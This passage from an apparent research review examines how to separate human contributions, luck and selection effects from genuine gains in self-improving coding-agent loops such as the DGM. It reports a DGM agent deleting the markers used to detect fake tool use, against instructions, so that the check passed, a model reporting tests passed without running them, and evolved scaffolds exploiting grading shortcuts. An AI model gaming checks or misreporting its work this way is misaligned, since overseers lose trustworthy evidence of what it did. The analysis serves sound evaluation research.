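A program could do the same job by following a rule, such as returning to the previous version after three failed modifications. People would still have written the rule, but it would apply equally to every run, the resources it used would count towards the budget, and anyone repeating the experiment would get the same help.

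The DGM does not appear to have needed this kind of rescue. Zhang and colleagues say that they monitored scores and code changes during their runs, and that the program evaluated proposed changes without human intervention.

### A perfect score that people rejected

In one DGM experiment, the top-scoring agent had cheated, and Zhang and colleagues caught it by reading its code. They were trying to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input gets very long, the model sometimes writes a tool call and a result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it listed six tests and reported that all had passed, although it had run none of them.

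The team scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for not inventing tool use. If it invented none, it could earn up to another point for actually using tools each time it called the model. To detect invented tool use, the program put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

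Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average of 1.67 out of 2. Its lineage had first improved the logging, then tried remedies such as deleting tool results from the text when no tool had run. Another agent reached 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check then detected nothing, although the model could still invent results.

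The cheating agent had the highest score, so any automatic rule based on the score would have selected it. Zhang and colleagues were right to reject it, but the result they describe as a genuine partial solution came from the agent with the second-highest score, which a human judgement put first. They had also hidden the checking code from the agents, because they found that cheating was more common when agents could see it.

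Inspection can itself introduce bias if people look closely only at results they doubt. A team that checks only its disappointing runs for faults and restarts the faulty ones will raise its average, even if the faults are real. Deciding in advance what to inspect, such as every change in the final lineage, would avoid this bias.

### The best of many noisy scores

Picking the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky one, even without cheating or interventions. Suppose a run produces 16 variants that can each solve 40% of tasks, and tests each on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant would score about 52%, 12 points above its true ability.

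| Equally good variants | Excess on 50 tasks | Excess on 200 tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 16 | 12 points | 6 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 7 points |

More variants make the problem worse, but slowly. Four times as many tasks cut it in half.

These figures are upper limits for variants that all have the same chance of solving any given task, because a run tests all its variants on the same tasks. Luck doesn't affect the tasks that are so easy every variant solves them or so hard that none does. Suppose that of the 50 tasks, every variant always solves 15, never solves 25, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other ten. The average score is still 40%, but the standard error falls to 3.2 points, and the best of 16 variants is expected to score less than six points above the average.

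The DGM's Polyglot score fell from 38.0% on the 50 search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which fits this range. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the drop on new tasks alone was probably a little larger. Some of the drop may be due to adaptation to the 50 tasks rather than luck. Rerunning the agent on the same tasks would remove the luck but not the adaptation, which can be detected only by testing on new tasks.

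Luck cannot explain the whole improvement. If the run had produced 80 unchanged copies of the seed, each with a 14% chance of solving each task, the best copy would have scored about 27% on average. The DGM's best agent scored much higher, and its score on the full benchmark was more than twice the seed's.

Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents in HGM solved all or most of their first ten tasks, but their scores then fell quickly as more results came in. HGM runs many tests at once, and easy tasks finish sooner, so an agent's early results come mostly from easy tasks. The effect had almost disappeared after 50 tests. A person who removed agents because of low early scores could easily remove the wrong ones.

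### A model that improved without changing

One way to measure luck is to put an unchanged system through the same process and see how much it appears to improve. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* while studying Qwen3-8B, a language model that trained on its own answers. Training changes a model's weights and the DGM and SICA do not, but the problem of comparing two noisy scores is the same.

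The team first gave the untrained model 200 mathematics problems twice, collecting one answer per problem each time. Six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, so the model seemed to have learned some problems and forgotten others. It was set to choose the most likely next piece of text at every step, which should give the same answer every time. Much of the variation came from servers processing several requests together. When the team sent requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to four.

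A test for new abilities gave a more misleading result. The team took 25 competition problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts, then gave the same model another 128 attempts at each, and it solved seven of the problems at least once. If the model had been trained between the two rounds, a paper might have reported that training had taught it to solve 28% of the problems it previously couldn't.

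All seven were single lucky answers, so requiring two correct answers removed every one. Repeating the control showed that this stricter test could still give false positives. Xu and colleagues compared 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model with one another, and across all 110 ordered pairs, the test found apparent new abilities in an average of 5.8% of the unsolved problems.

To correct for this, they combined all 11 evaluations into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each apparent gain against it statistically. With this test, they found no gains in further evaluations of the untrained model, but did find some after real training. Of 22 problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved, a model trained on a stronger model's answers improved on eight to 11, while models trained on their own answers improved on at most two.

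The choice of run also affected whether one self-training method appeared to gain more problems than it lost. The method lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one it gained, depending on the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run.

### Can a loop tell which variants are better?

If scores are this noisy, a loop may often keep the wrong variants. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,030 runs of seven methods that improve an agent's instructions, memory or scaffold without changing its model. They argue that such loops stall mainly because they cannot identify good changes, and seldom because they fail to propose any.

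To test the proposals, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 sets of instructions, called skills, for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They ran each skill 16 times on each of ten tasks that were not used to write it. With a two-hour limit, the success rate was 49.2% with the average skill and 57.5% with the best. Part of that gap comes from the same luck involved in picking the best of many. When they chose the best skill for each task and corrected for luck, an advantage of about three percentage points remained. Some skills were useful, but most of the improvements were small.

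They then tested whether common selection rules could find the better skills in another pool of 100. A rule based on success, applied to one attempt with each of two skills, picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of each attempt picked it between 45% and 49% of the time.

This test is harsh because a single success or failure gives very little information. The DGM compares variants on at least 60 tasks, and its total gain of 30 points is much larger than the differences in this pool. The result applies more to choices between closely matched variants, which come up repeatedly in any long run.

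Such errors can add up over a run. Zeng and colleagues studied eight runs each of GEPA, which rewrites prompts, and SkillOpt-Lite, which rewrites skills. By the scores recorded during the runs, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. The team then retested every version on the same tasks, eight times per task instead of once. On the retest, the agents' scores had changed by between −3.2 and +0.4 points, so most of the measured improvement came from lucky scores.

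Zeng and colleagues examined large gains, using 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains of more than three points. For each combination, they added to the original agent only the one instruction that seemed most responsible, and this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction usually exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When they repaired grading that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Exploiting a grading quirk helps on nearly every task at once, so even a noisy loop can detect the improvement.

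These findings may not carry over fully to agents that rewrite large amounts of their own code, because the tests of proposals and selection rules used only text skills on one benchmark. But the DGM also evaluates agents with pass-or-fail tests, and its hallucination experiment produced the same kind of shortcut.

### Choosing without test scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each round of their ELITE method, a model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation. It applies each one to a separate copy of that agent. An automatic check removes any versions that lack a required part or do not compile. The model then reads the remaining versions, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a new agent that combines them. If the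 new agent passes a stricter check that it runs properly, it replaces the current one.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, using the same seed and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide the search. None of the methods saw tasks from the other two benchmarks.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro, search tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
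|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the version with the best score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

In one variation, the program tested the seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the one that scored best instead of combining them. The score reported for this variation comes from a single run, while the other evolved agents' scores are averages over three runs.

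ELITE nearly matched the other methods on the tasks they had used for selection, and did better on the rest. The DGM's score rose by 26.7 points on the search tasks and fell slightly elsewhere. Selecting by score also gave ELITE its highest result on Pro, but it scored lower than the seed on Polyglot. One would expect these results if selecting on a fixed set of tasks partly adapts an agent to those tasks. The pattern was weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, where the DGM's agent improved by six points on Verified and ELITE's by 8.7.

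The original DGM's SWE-bench agent had carried over to Polyglot much better, but its seed solved only 14.2% of Polyglot, so there were many general weaknesses to fix. The seed in Ren and colleagues' comparison already solved 64.0%.

ELITE still involves human selection. People wrote the automatic checks, and without those checks the final agent was worse than the seed agent on all three benchmarks. People also set the number of versions built per round at seven and gave the model five questions for assessing each change, such as whether it conflicts with another change or is too complicated.

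Reading code also does not reliably identify the best version. In one run, Ren and colleagues later scored the seven versions used to make the first accepted agent. Six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the Pro tasks, and one solved 3.3%. The combined agent solved 81.7%, more than five of the seven. Over ten rounds, the program accepted five new agents, two of which were worse than their predecessors. The method's main practical advantage is that it is faster and cheaper, taking about five hours and $8, against 43 hours and $45 for the DGM.

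Another option is to keep the scores but demand more evidence before replacing an agent. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out a condition under which a changed agent is better overall, even if it gets worse at some tasks it used to handle:

overall gain ≥ gain from failed tasks − (share of successes × average change on tasks that used to succeed)

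Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. A change adds five points to its overall score through tasks that used to fail, and shifts its results on the other tasks by an average of eight points. If that shift is all loss, it lowers the overall score by 0.5 × 8, or four points, so the agent gains at least one point. Cai and colleagues would adopt the change only if this minimum gain stayed above zero after subtracting the possible measurement error, so an error of two points would block it.

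As an agent gets better, the remaining gains become too small to confirm under such a cautious rule, so improvement stops before the agent is perfect. The DGM can use a looser rule for its archive, because a weak variant there does no harm unless the program builds on it. A stricter rule would be more useful for choosing the final agent.

### Which run to publish

A team that has finished several runs can mislead readers by reporting only the best one. The three Polyglot runs of the DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Their scores are on 50 tasks and so come in steps of two points, and the only three scores that fit both figures are 38%, 42% and 42%. The headline Polyglot result, 38.0%, was therefore probably the lowest of the three.

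These reruns show that the DGM reliably finds an agent that scores about 40% on those tasks. They do not correct for picking the best variant within each run, because each of the three scores partly reflects luck and adaptation to the tasks. The average of 40.7% is therefore not a substitute for the best agent's 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues could repeat the Polyglot experiment because testing one agent on 60 tasks cost only about $5. The same number of tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench, and they did not rerun the SWE-bench experiment that produced their headline result.

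The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Zeng and colleagues use a standard formula, which for the usual levels of confidence comes to roughly this:

runs per method = 2 × (2.8 / difference in points)² × variance of a single run's score

The variance between runs includes noise in the tests and real differences between the agents the runs produce. In nine papers on improving agents, the proposed method led its closest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about five runs per method on the least noisy of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Comparing four methods on Terminal-Bench with one run each would identify the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

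The DGM's effects are larger, so they are easier to confirm. If its SWE-bench scores varied between runs about as much as scores on Terminal-Bench, three runs of each version would be enough to confirm that using its archive scores ten points higher than always choosing the best agent. Three runs of the full DGM would cost about $66,000. Confirming a 3.4-point lead with 23 runs would cost about $500,000 for the DGM alone.

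## How much of the improvement the human steps explain

A human step's contribution to a run's result is the difference between the score the run reached and the score it would have reached if people had skipped the step or done it differently. The original run gives only the first score, so researchers have to estimate the second from a new run. They also have to decide what replaces the step in the new run. No run can start without a seed agent, for example, so they can only compare the original seed agent with a different one.

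### When the seed agent makes every change

In the DGM's fixed-modifier run, the hand-written seed agent made every edit, whichever parent the program had chosen, to remove self-modification. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent when the seed makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
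| Best agent from the full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Gain without self-modification | 19 of 30 points (63%) | 14 of 24 points (58%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of those changes and o1 chose what to change, so the 19 points reflect the ability of two AI models as well as the seed's tools, the diagnosis prompt, the selection rules and about $10,000 of computing. The 63% is therefore not a human share. The comparison supports only the conclusion that this much improvement was possible with a modifier that never got better.

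The other 11 points don't isolate the effect of self-modification either. The full run cost about twice as much as the fixed-modifier run. Gains in the fixed-modifier run had levelled off, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a bigger budget would have closed the gap. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, 51.3% of variants could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the seed made every change. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 usable variants against 26. Some of the lead may therefore come from having more working variants to choose from, which is a real benefit of a better modifier but a more modest one than better ideas.

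The percentages also depend on very few runs. On SWE-bench, the share would fall to 47% if a rerun lowered the fixed-modifier score by five points, and rise to 80% if it raised the score by five. On Polyglot, using the 40.7% average of the three full runs instead of the headline 38.0% lowers the share from 58% to 52%.

### Why the shares do not add up

Removing self-modification lowered the DGM's SWE-bench score by 11 points, and removing the archive lowered it by 27. These drops add up to 38 points, which is more than the DGM's total gain of 30.

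Self-modification and the archive each add more when the other is present. Without an archive, a damaged agent has to make the next edit, and self-modification raised the score by only three points, from 20% to 23%. With an archive, it added 11 points. About eight points therefore depended on having both parts. Removing either part loses all eight, so adding the two losses together counts them twice.

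One paper could report that self-modification accounts for 37% of the gain and another that the archive accounts for 90%. Both could be right about how much of the gain is lost when that part is removed, even though the shares add up to more than 100%. Estimates for individual human steps would have the same problem. If a good starting agent makes a good prompt more useful, their separate effects won't add up to the total.

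### Dividing the gain between two parts

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a joint gain among the parts that produced it. The method adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each part raises the result when added. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

Two parts can be added in only two orders, but the calculation needs scores for four conditions: neither part, each part alone, and both. Zhang and colleagues report three of these. The missing one is a run in which the seed agent makes every change and always edits the latest working variant. Suppose this run would have stayed at the seed's 20%.

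| Order | Added by self-modification | Added by the archive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-modification first | 3 points (20% to 23%) | 27 points (23% to 50%) |
| Archive first | 11 points (39% to 50%) | 19 points (20% to 39%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 23 points |

The two values now add up to 30. On Polyglot, the same assumption gives self-modification 5 points and the archive 19.

These results depend on the assumption about the missing run. For every point that run would have gained, each part's share falls by half a point and the share for the rest of the loop, which includes the models, the prompts and repeated testing, rises by one point.

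| Assumed score with neither part | Self-modification | Archive | Rest of the loop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 7 | 23 | 0 |
| 23% | 5.5 | 21.5 | 3 |
| 30% | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 34% | 0 | 16 | 14 |

A score well above 20% is quite possible, because an intact seed agent could still repair the latest variant after a bad change. In the run without an archive, the damaged variant had to repair itself. The archive's 16-point lead over self-modification is more reliable because it depends only on the two published scores, 39% and 23%.

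The split also depends on which parts the calculation includes. Suppose o1's diagnosis counts as a third part, no gain is possible without it, and diagnosis alone achieves nothing. The Shapley values become 13.7 points for diagnosis, 12.2 for the archive and 4.2 for self-modification, although none of the DGM's scores has changed. A human share calculated this way would depend heavily on how finely someone divided the human work.

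The 7 points also don't correspond to any run. The useful figure for a team deciding whether to let its modifier change is 11 points, the loss from removing self-modification while keeping everything else the same. The Shapley value is for dividing credit among the parts, and a paper that reports one should list those parts and publish every score used to calculate it.

All four scores do exist for one pair of human-written rules. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, the study of permission-checking programs, Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules partway through 72 runs. They then varied whether updated tests decided which program the model could edit next, and whether they decided which program went into use. On independently written tests, these were the numbers of runs that ended with a fully correct program:

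| | Old results decide what goes into use | Updated tests decide what goes into use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old results decide what the model edits | 32 | 70 |
| Updated tests decide what the model edits | 32 | 71 |

The Shapley values are 38.5 runs for checking what goes into use and 0.5 for checking what the model edits. The two rules barely affect each other, so removing one at a time would give almost the same values. The DGM's parts interact much more, so how the credit is divided matters there.

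### A comparison for each human step

People can change or remove most human steps and run the loop again, but the comparisons differ in what they can isolate.

| Human step | Comparison | What it can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | The same loop from a weaker or better-equipped seed | How far the final score depends on the starting tools | Which tool mattered, if several changed at once |
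| Modification prompt | The same loop with hints or private tests removed | What that text added for these models | Whether another model would have needed it |
| Acceptance and selection rules | Stored variants and results, judged by another rule | The effect of the rule on one decision | What later variants would have looked like |
| Repairs | A new run without interventions | The combined effect of all the repairs | Which repair mattered |

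Several small tests of a prompt are more informative than one large one. For the DGM, one version could leave out the private tests, another the advice to modify existing tools, and a third the "edit_line_ranges" example from the Polyglot run. On Polyglot, at the DGM's prices, testing 80 variants on 60 tasks each would cost at most about $400, plus the cost of writing the changes. If the score stays the same after a deletion, that hint was probably unnecessary. But o1 may have learned the same advice in training, so the result wouldn't show that the agents discovered the idea themselves.

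Weakening the seed agent by removing a tool leaves more to fix, but it also makes the first fixes harder, because that agent makes them. A researcher can separate these two effects by having a well-equipped agent modify a bare one, then testing the opposite pairing.

The acceptance rule also has an easily run control, the null loop, which Chen and colleagues describe in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. No proposed change in a null loop can help. If the loop tests 80 proposals and accepts each one that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four on average by luck, assuming the errors in the scores are independent. A real run has to do clearly better than its null loop to show that the rule finds improvements.

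A run with no interventions is the most direct test of the repairs, but it can't separate the effects of different kinds of repair. In Wang's kitchen-robot run, some repairs restarted crashed processes and others changed what the agents knew about the robot. Without either kind, the loop might have stopped after a few rounds. That would show that the loop needed someone to keep it running, but not whether it needed anyone's ideas, which is a much more interesting question. A better comparison would restart crashed processes in both runs but make the other repairs in only one.

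### Replaying stored decisions

A team can often study an acceptance rule without a new run. If the team has kept all the candidates and their test results, a program can apply a different rule to the same candidates and show which ones that rule would have chosen.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* used 432 stored sets of candidate programs to compare its two rules for cases where no candidate passes. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one in use in 3.2% of the sets, and going back to the original never did. All of the unsafe cases came from three lineages, so the 3.2% could easily differ in another set of runs.

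The team also replayed the final choice in the 48 runs whose permission rules had changed after 100 edits. Choosing by the old scores gave a fully correct program in 10 of the 48 archives, while choosing by scores from the updated tests did so in all of them. On independently written tests, the counts were 9 and 42.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), a study of programs that evolve scaffolds, Ding, Lu and colleagues examined a similar choice of which scaffold to keep. People set the rule for this choice before the run, and the program applies it at the end. For each of 16 runs, they compared the scaffold that scored best on the search tasks with the one that scored best on separate validation tasks. Choosing by validation score raised the average result on a third, held-out set by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 0.8 points on a mathematics benchmark. It helped in ten runs and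 hurt in six.

Replay works well for a final choice because no later steps depend on it. Earlier in a run, the first decision that comes out differently changes the next parent, and the record contains no children of a parent the loop never selected. Replaying the kitchen run could show which later changes would have passed its original acceptance tests, but not what the agents would have built on those changes.

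Replay also cannot measure the effect of a repair to the evidence. After people corrected the visibility diagnosis in the kitchen run, the agents wrote their proposals in response to the new message, so there are no later proposals written in response to the old one.

### Why early repairs are the hardest to measure

The visibility repair came after round 2 of 123. Before the repair, the agent was trying to improve the ranking of visible look-alikes of the target. Wang reports that by round 16 the robot searched whenever it couldn't see its target.

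A second run without the repair would differ from the original in almost every later round, and any of those differences could affect the outcome. The agent might also have reached the same idea later. If it had done so by round 30, the repair would have saved some weeks of work but might have made no difference by round 123, so the repair's measured value would depend on when the two runs were compared.

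Defining "the same run without that repair" also requires deciding how people would have behaved for the other 121 rounds. Somebody who left the fault alone in round 2 would probably have noticed it in round 8. Many later repairs responded to problems in code that might never have existed without the first repair, and people twice changed the model behind the agents.

With 113 repairs, a full Shapley calculation would need a result for every combination of repairs made and withheld, or about 10³⁴ runs. Even leaving out one repair at a time would take 113 runs of several weeks each. Comparing repair policies is more realistic. One set of runs could allow only infrastructure repairs, and another could also allow corrections to the evaluator, with the rules for both written in advance.

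To measure the effect of a single repair, a team can save a complete copy of the run just before making it, then continue several copies with the repair and several without for the same number of rounds. Ten rounds would be enough to see whether agents stop ranking look-alikes and start searching, but not whether the robot eventually reaches the fridge shelf. The success rate on the fridge task was zero throughout, so useful comparisons in such a run have to measure something that changed, such as how often the robot finds its target.

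### The swap test

Comparing the full DGM with its fixed-modifier run shows whether letting the modifier change helps. It doesn't show that the agent from round 60 is a better modifier than the agent from round 1, because the modifiers in the two runs worked on different agents.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, two agents both score zero, but any modifier would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early modifier works on the first agent and a later modifier on the second, the later modifier appears far better, although the two modifiers are equally good. The opposite error is just as likely. A bare seed is easier to improve than a polished agent, so gains can shrink while the modifier gets better. Chen and colleagues prove that when each state of a system comes with only one modifier, no amount of data from ordinary runs can distinguish a better modifier from an agent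 that is easier to improve.

A swap test can show whether a later modifier produces better agents than an earlier one. It gives both modifiers identical copies of one starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce on tasks not used in the search. For the DGM, the seed agent and the final agent could each write 20 variants of the seed. Testing all 40 variants on 60 tasks would cost about $200 on Polyglot or $14,000 on SWE-bench, both less than one full DGM run on SWE-bench.

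Few studies have tested whether a system's improved improver outperforms the original or a human-built one, and the results are mixed. In MetaRSI, a system that updates its own improvement procedure, the updated procedure added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system and the original procedure added 4.9. Only the 2.3-point difference is evidence that the updated procedure is better. In AIDE², an agent discovered by the loop and an agent engineered by people each improved the same starting system in three runs. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers reported as inconclusive. In STOP, the improved improver beat the initial one when the language model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

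The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* is close to a swap test. Chen and colleagues don't count it as one because the evolved task agent moved to the new task along with the evolved meta agent. But the evolved meta agent did almost as well with an unevolved task agent, which seems to answer most of their objection.

A later modifier can also win a swap test by copying features it already has. The DGM's final agent has an editor that can replace part of a file. If it can read its own code, it could add that editor to the seed in one step, and the score would rise without any new discovery. Chen and colleagues similarly reject one comparison because the notes a system inherited contained parts of solutions to the new tasks. Using a starting agent with different weaknesses would reduce this risk. Using several would be better still, since a modifier may be good at improving one design and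 poor at another.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

A run also uses a great deal of computing, and people decide how much. The same amount of computing could instead give the unmodified seed agent more attempts at each task, which researchers call test-time scaling. This is a demanding comparison for a self-modifying loop because it involves no redesign of the agent.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Every method started from a scaffold (which they call a harness) with one command-line tool and was limited to five rounds or attempts. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. For the last column, the methods could use each task's tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

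| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold changed separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Scaffold evolution raised the score from 67.6% to 79.0%, but five attempts with the original scaffold reach 82.0%. Most of the rise came from making more attempts. Wang and colleagues also compare the same 82.0% with a single-attempt figure of 69.7% for scaffold evolution. That comparison is too harsh on scaffold evolution, because the 82.0% still depends on picking a successful attempt out of five.

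Making more attempts with an old scaffold costs money on every new task, while a better scaffold can be reused, so evolution could still be worthwhile in the long run. The team evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best ones, and tested those on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, which gives no sign of a reusable improvement. However, a gain of a few points could have gone undetected with so few tasks, and evolution ran for only five rounds, compared with the DGM's 80.

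The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules an agent has to work out. The score compares the agent's efficiency with a human's. This time the loop started from VISTA, a strong human-designed scaffold, with its memory features switched off. Each agent had 2,000 actions per game.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model company's own coding agent | 44.3 | 4.6 |
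| Reduced VISTA, unchanged | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent can change its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent can also change skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Opus, letting the agent change its scaffold raised the score in 19 of the 25 games, left it the same in two and lowered it in four. A bare seed can't explain these gains. Extra actions can't either, because the budgets were equal. The advantage was smaller on a set of longer simulation games with a 12-hour limit, at 13.3% with Opus and 8.5% with GPT-5.4.

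The ARC results also show the gains from a human step and from the agent's changes separately. With GPT-5.6 Terra, replacing the company's scaffold with the human-designed reduced VISTA added 16.5 points, about half the total gain, and the agent's own changes added 17.1. With Opus, the same replacement made almost no difference, and the agent's changes added 34.2. This split depends on the order of the two steps, and nobody tested the agent's changes on top of the companies' own scaffolds.

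Wang and colleagues suggest that the games suited the loop because they left more room for improvement, needed special tools and gave detailed feedback. But the scaffolds adapted to one game at a time, so the gains show useful adaptation within a task rather than a generally better agent.

Zhang and colleagues did not publish a comparison of this kind for the DGM. Their best SWE-bench agent makes several attempts at a problem and chooses among them, and they say the better agents cost more to run than the seed. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore come from test-time scaling that the agent built into its own scaffold. Researchers could measure how much by giving the seed the same number of attempts and a model to choose among them.

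### Shortcuts that people left in the tasks

Ding and colleagues tried to measure the effect of extra computing and of the tasks themselves. They compared four versions of an agent: the starting scaffold, the starting scaffold with as much computing as the evolved one, the evolved scaffold, and the evolved scaffold with its shortcuts disabled. By a shortcut they mean anything that exploits a pattern in the benchmark without making the agent better at the job. Three subtractions then divide the gain:

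- shortcuts = evolved scaffold − evolved scaffold without shortcuts
- extra computing = starting scaffold with matched computing − starting scaffold
- remainder = evolved scaffold without shortcuts − starting scaffold with matched computing

In one run on LiveMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, an agent solved seven more of the 35 search questions after its scaffold had evolved. Four of the seven came from shortcuts and two from extra computing, leaving one that neither explains.

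The team studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, and 21 had a statistically significant gain. On average, 54% of the gain came from shortcuts and 14% from extra computing. These shares depend on the tasks, as averaging the results by benchmark shows.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Shortcuts | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
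| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The people who wrote the LiveMath questions introduced the main shortcut. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and the option stating this was always the right answer. All three evolution methods found the pattern. The held-out questions had it too, so testing on them didn't expose the shortcut. One small model with an evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

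On ALFWorld, people chose Claude Opus 4.8 to write scaffolds for much smaller models. For the two smallest models, Opus wrote programs that solved every search task without calling the small model. The gain there came mostly from Opus's knowledge of the benchmark, which reached the agent because of how people had paired the models.

SWE-bench is the benchmark most relevant to the DGM, and its 90% remainder is encouraging. But Ding and colleagues treat the remainder only as an upper limit on real improvement, since their audit may miss shortcuts. In two of the five SWE-bench combinations, the remainder was 100% of the gain, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. An AI agent carries out the audit, but a person approves how the agent matches computing power and which shortcuts it disables.

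### Confounds or ordinary set-up?

One could treat the human steps as confounds, meaning other possible causes that an experiment has not separated from the one it studies. On this view, a paper that presents a 30-point rise as self-improvement credits the agent with gains that may be due to gaps in the seed, the prompt or the archive. One could also treat these steps as the ordinary set-up that every experiment needs.

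Whether the human steps count as set-up or as confounds depends on the comparison. The full DGM and the fixed-modifier run used the same seed, prompt and archive, so these are set-up for that comparison, and none of them alone can explain the 11-point difference. They do limit how widely the result applies, since self-modification added 11 points with this archive and only three without one. They are confounds for the 30-point rise over the seed, because that comparison changes the modifier, the number of attempts and the amount of selection all at once.

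Repairs during a run are harder to defend as set-up, because people make them after seeing results. They can still count as set-up if both sides of a comparison receive them, as they did when Jiang and colleagues ran CARE's new model and the commercial model in the same software.

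## What a study should disclose so that others can check it

Measuring what people contributed to a run requires knowing what they did. Most papers omit this, and the most detailed count of reporting habits in the field did not cover it.

### What studies report now

For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint site arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. They kept the 114 studies that ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result, and coded the full text of each on 30 points. In 90 of the 114, the authors call their own system recursively self-improving.

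The reporting standard developed from this census requires different evidence for different claims. The last column gives the share of studies that report the central part of each requirement.

| Claim | What the study should report | Studies that do |
|---|---|---:|
| The final agent is better | First and final agents compared on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Separate test scores at rounds chosen in advance, next to the loop's own scores | 27 of the 45 making the claim (60%) |
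| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more full runs from the same start, with their spread | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improvement procedure got better | Earlier and later procedures applied to identical starting systems with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 making the claim (15%) |

Studies test the final agent much more often than the process that produced it. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report a related comparison, and the study's own method wins in 22. Most of these comparisons are between a changing procedure and a frozen one, or between two methods, but the claim needs the swap test. Only six of the 90 studies combine separate tests across rounds, repeated runs and a baseline with an equal budget.

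The 60% figure for the final agent is probably too high. An AI assistant proposed the first codes. A person then coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the assistant's codes. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the human coder on 174, so the assistant was wrong on about 19% of the 900 codes. In the checked sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems were tested on unused tasks, and 14% of the studies audited reruns.

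The finding on reruns is more reliable than the one on unused tasks. Before the third reader stepped in, the assistant and the human coder agreed about reruns on 97% of the studies, but about unused tasks on only 67%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.87 for reruns and 0.36 for unused tasks. A separate blind coding covered the comparisons of improvement procedures. Nobody individually checked the other codes outside the sample.

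### No item for human help

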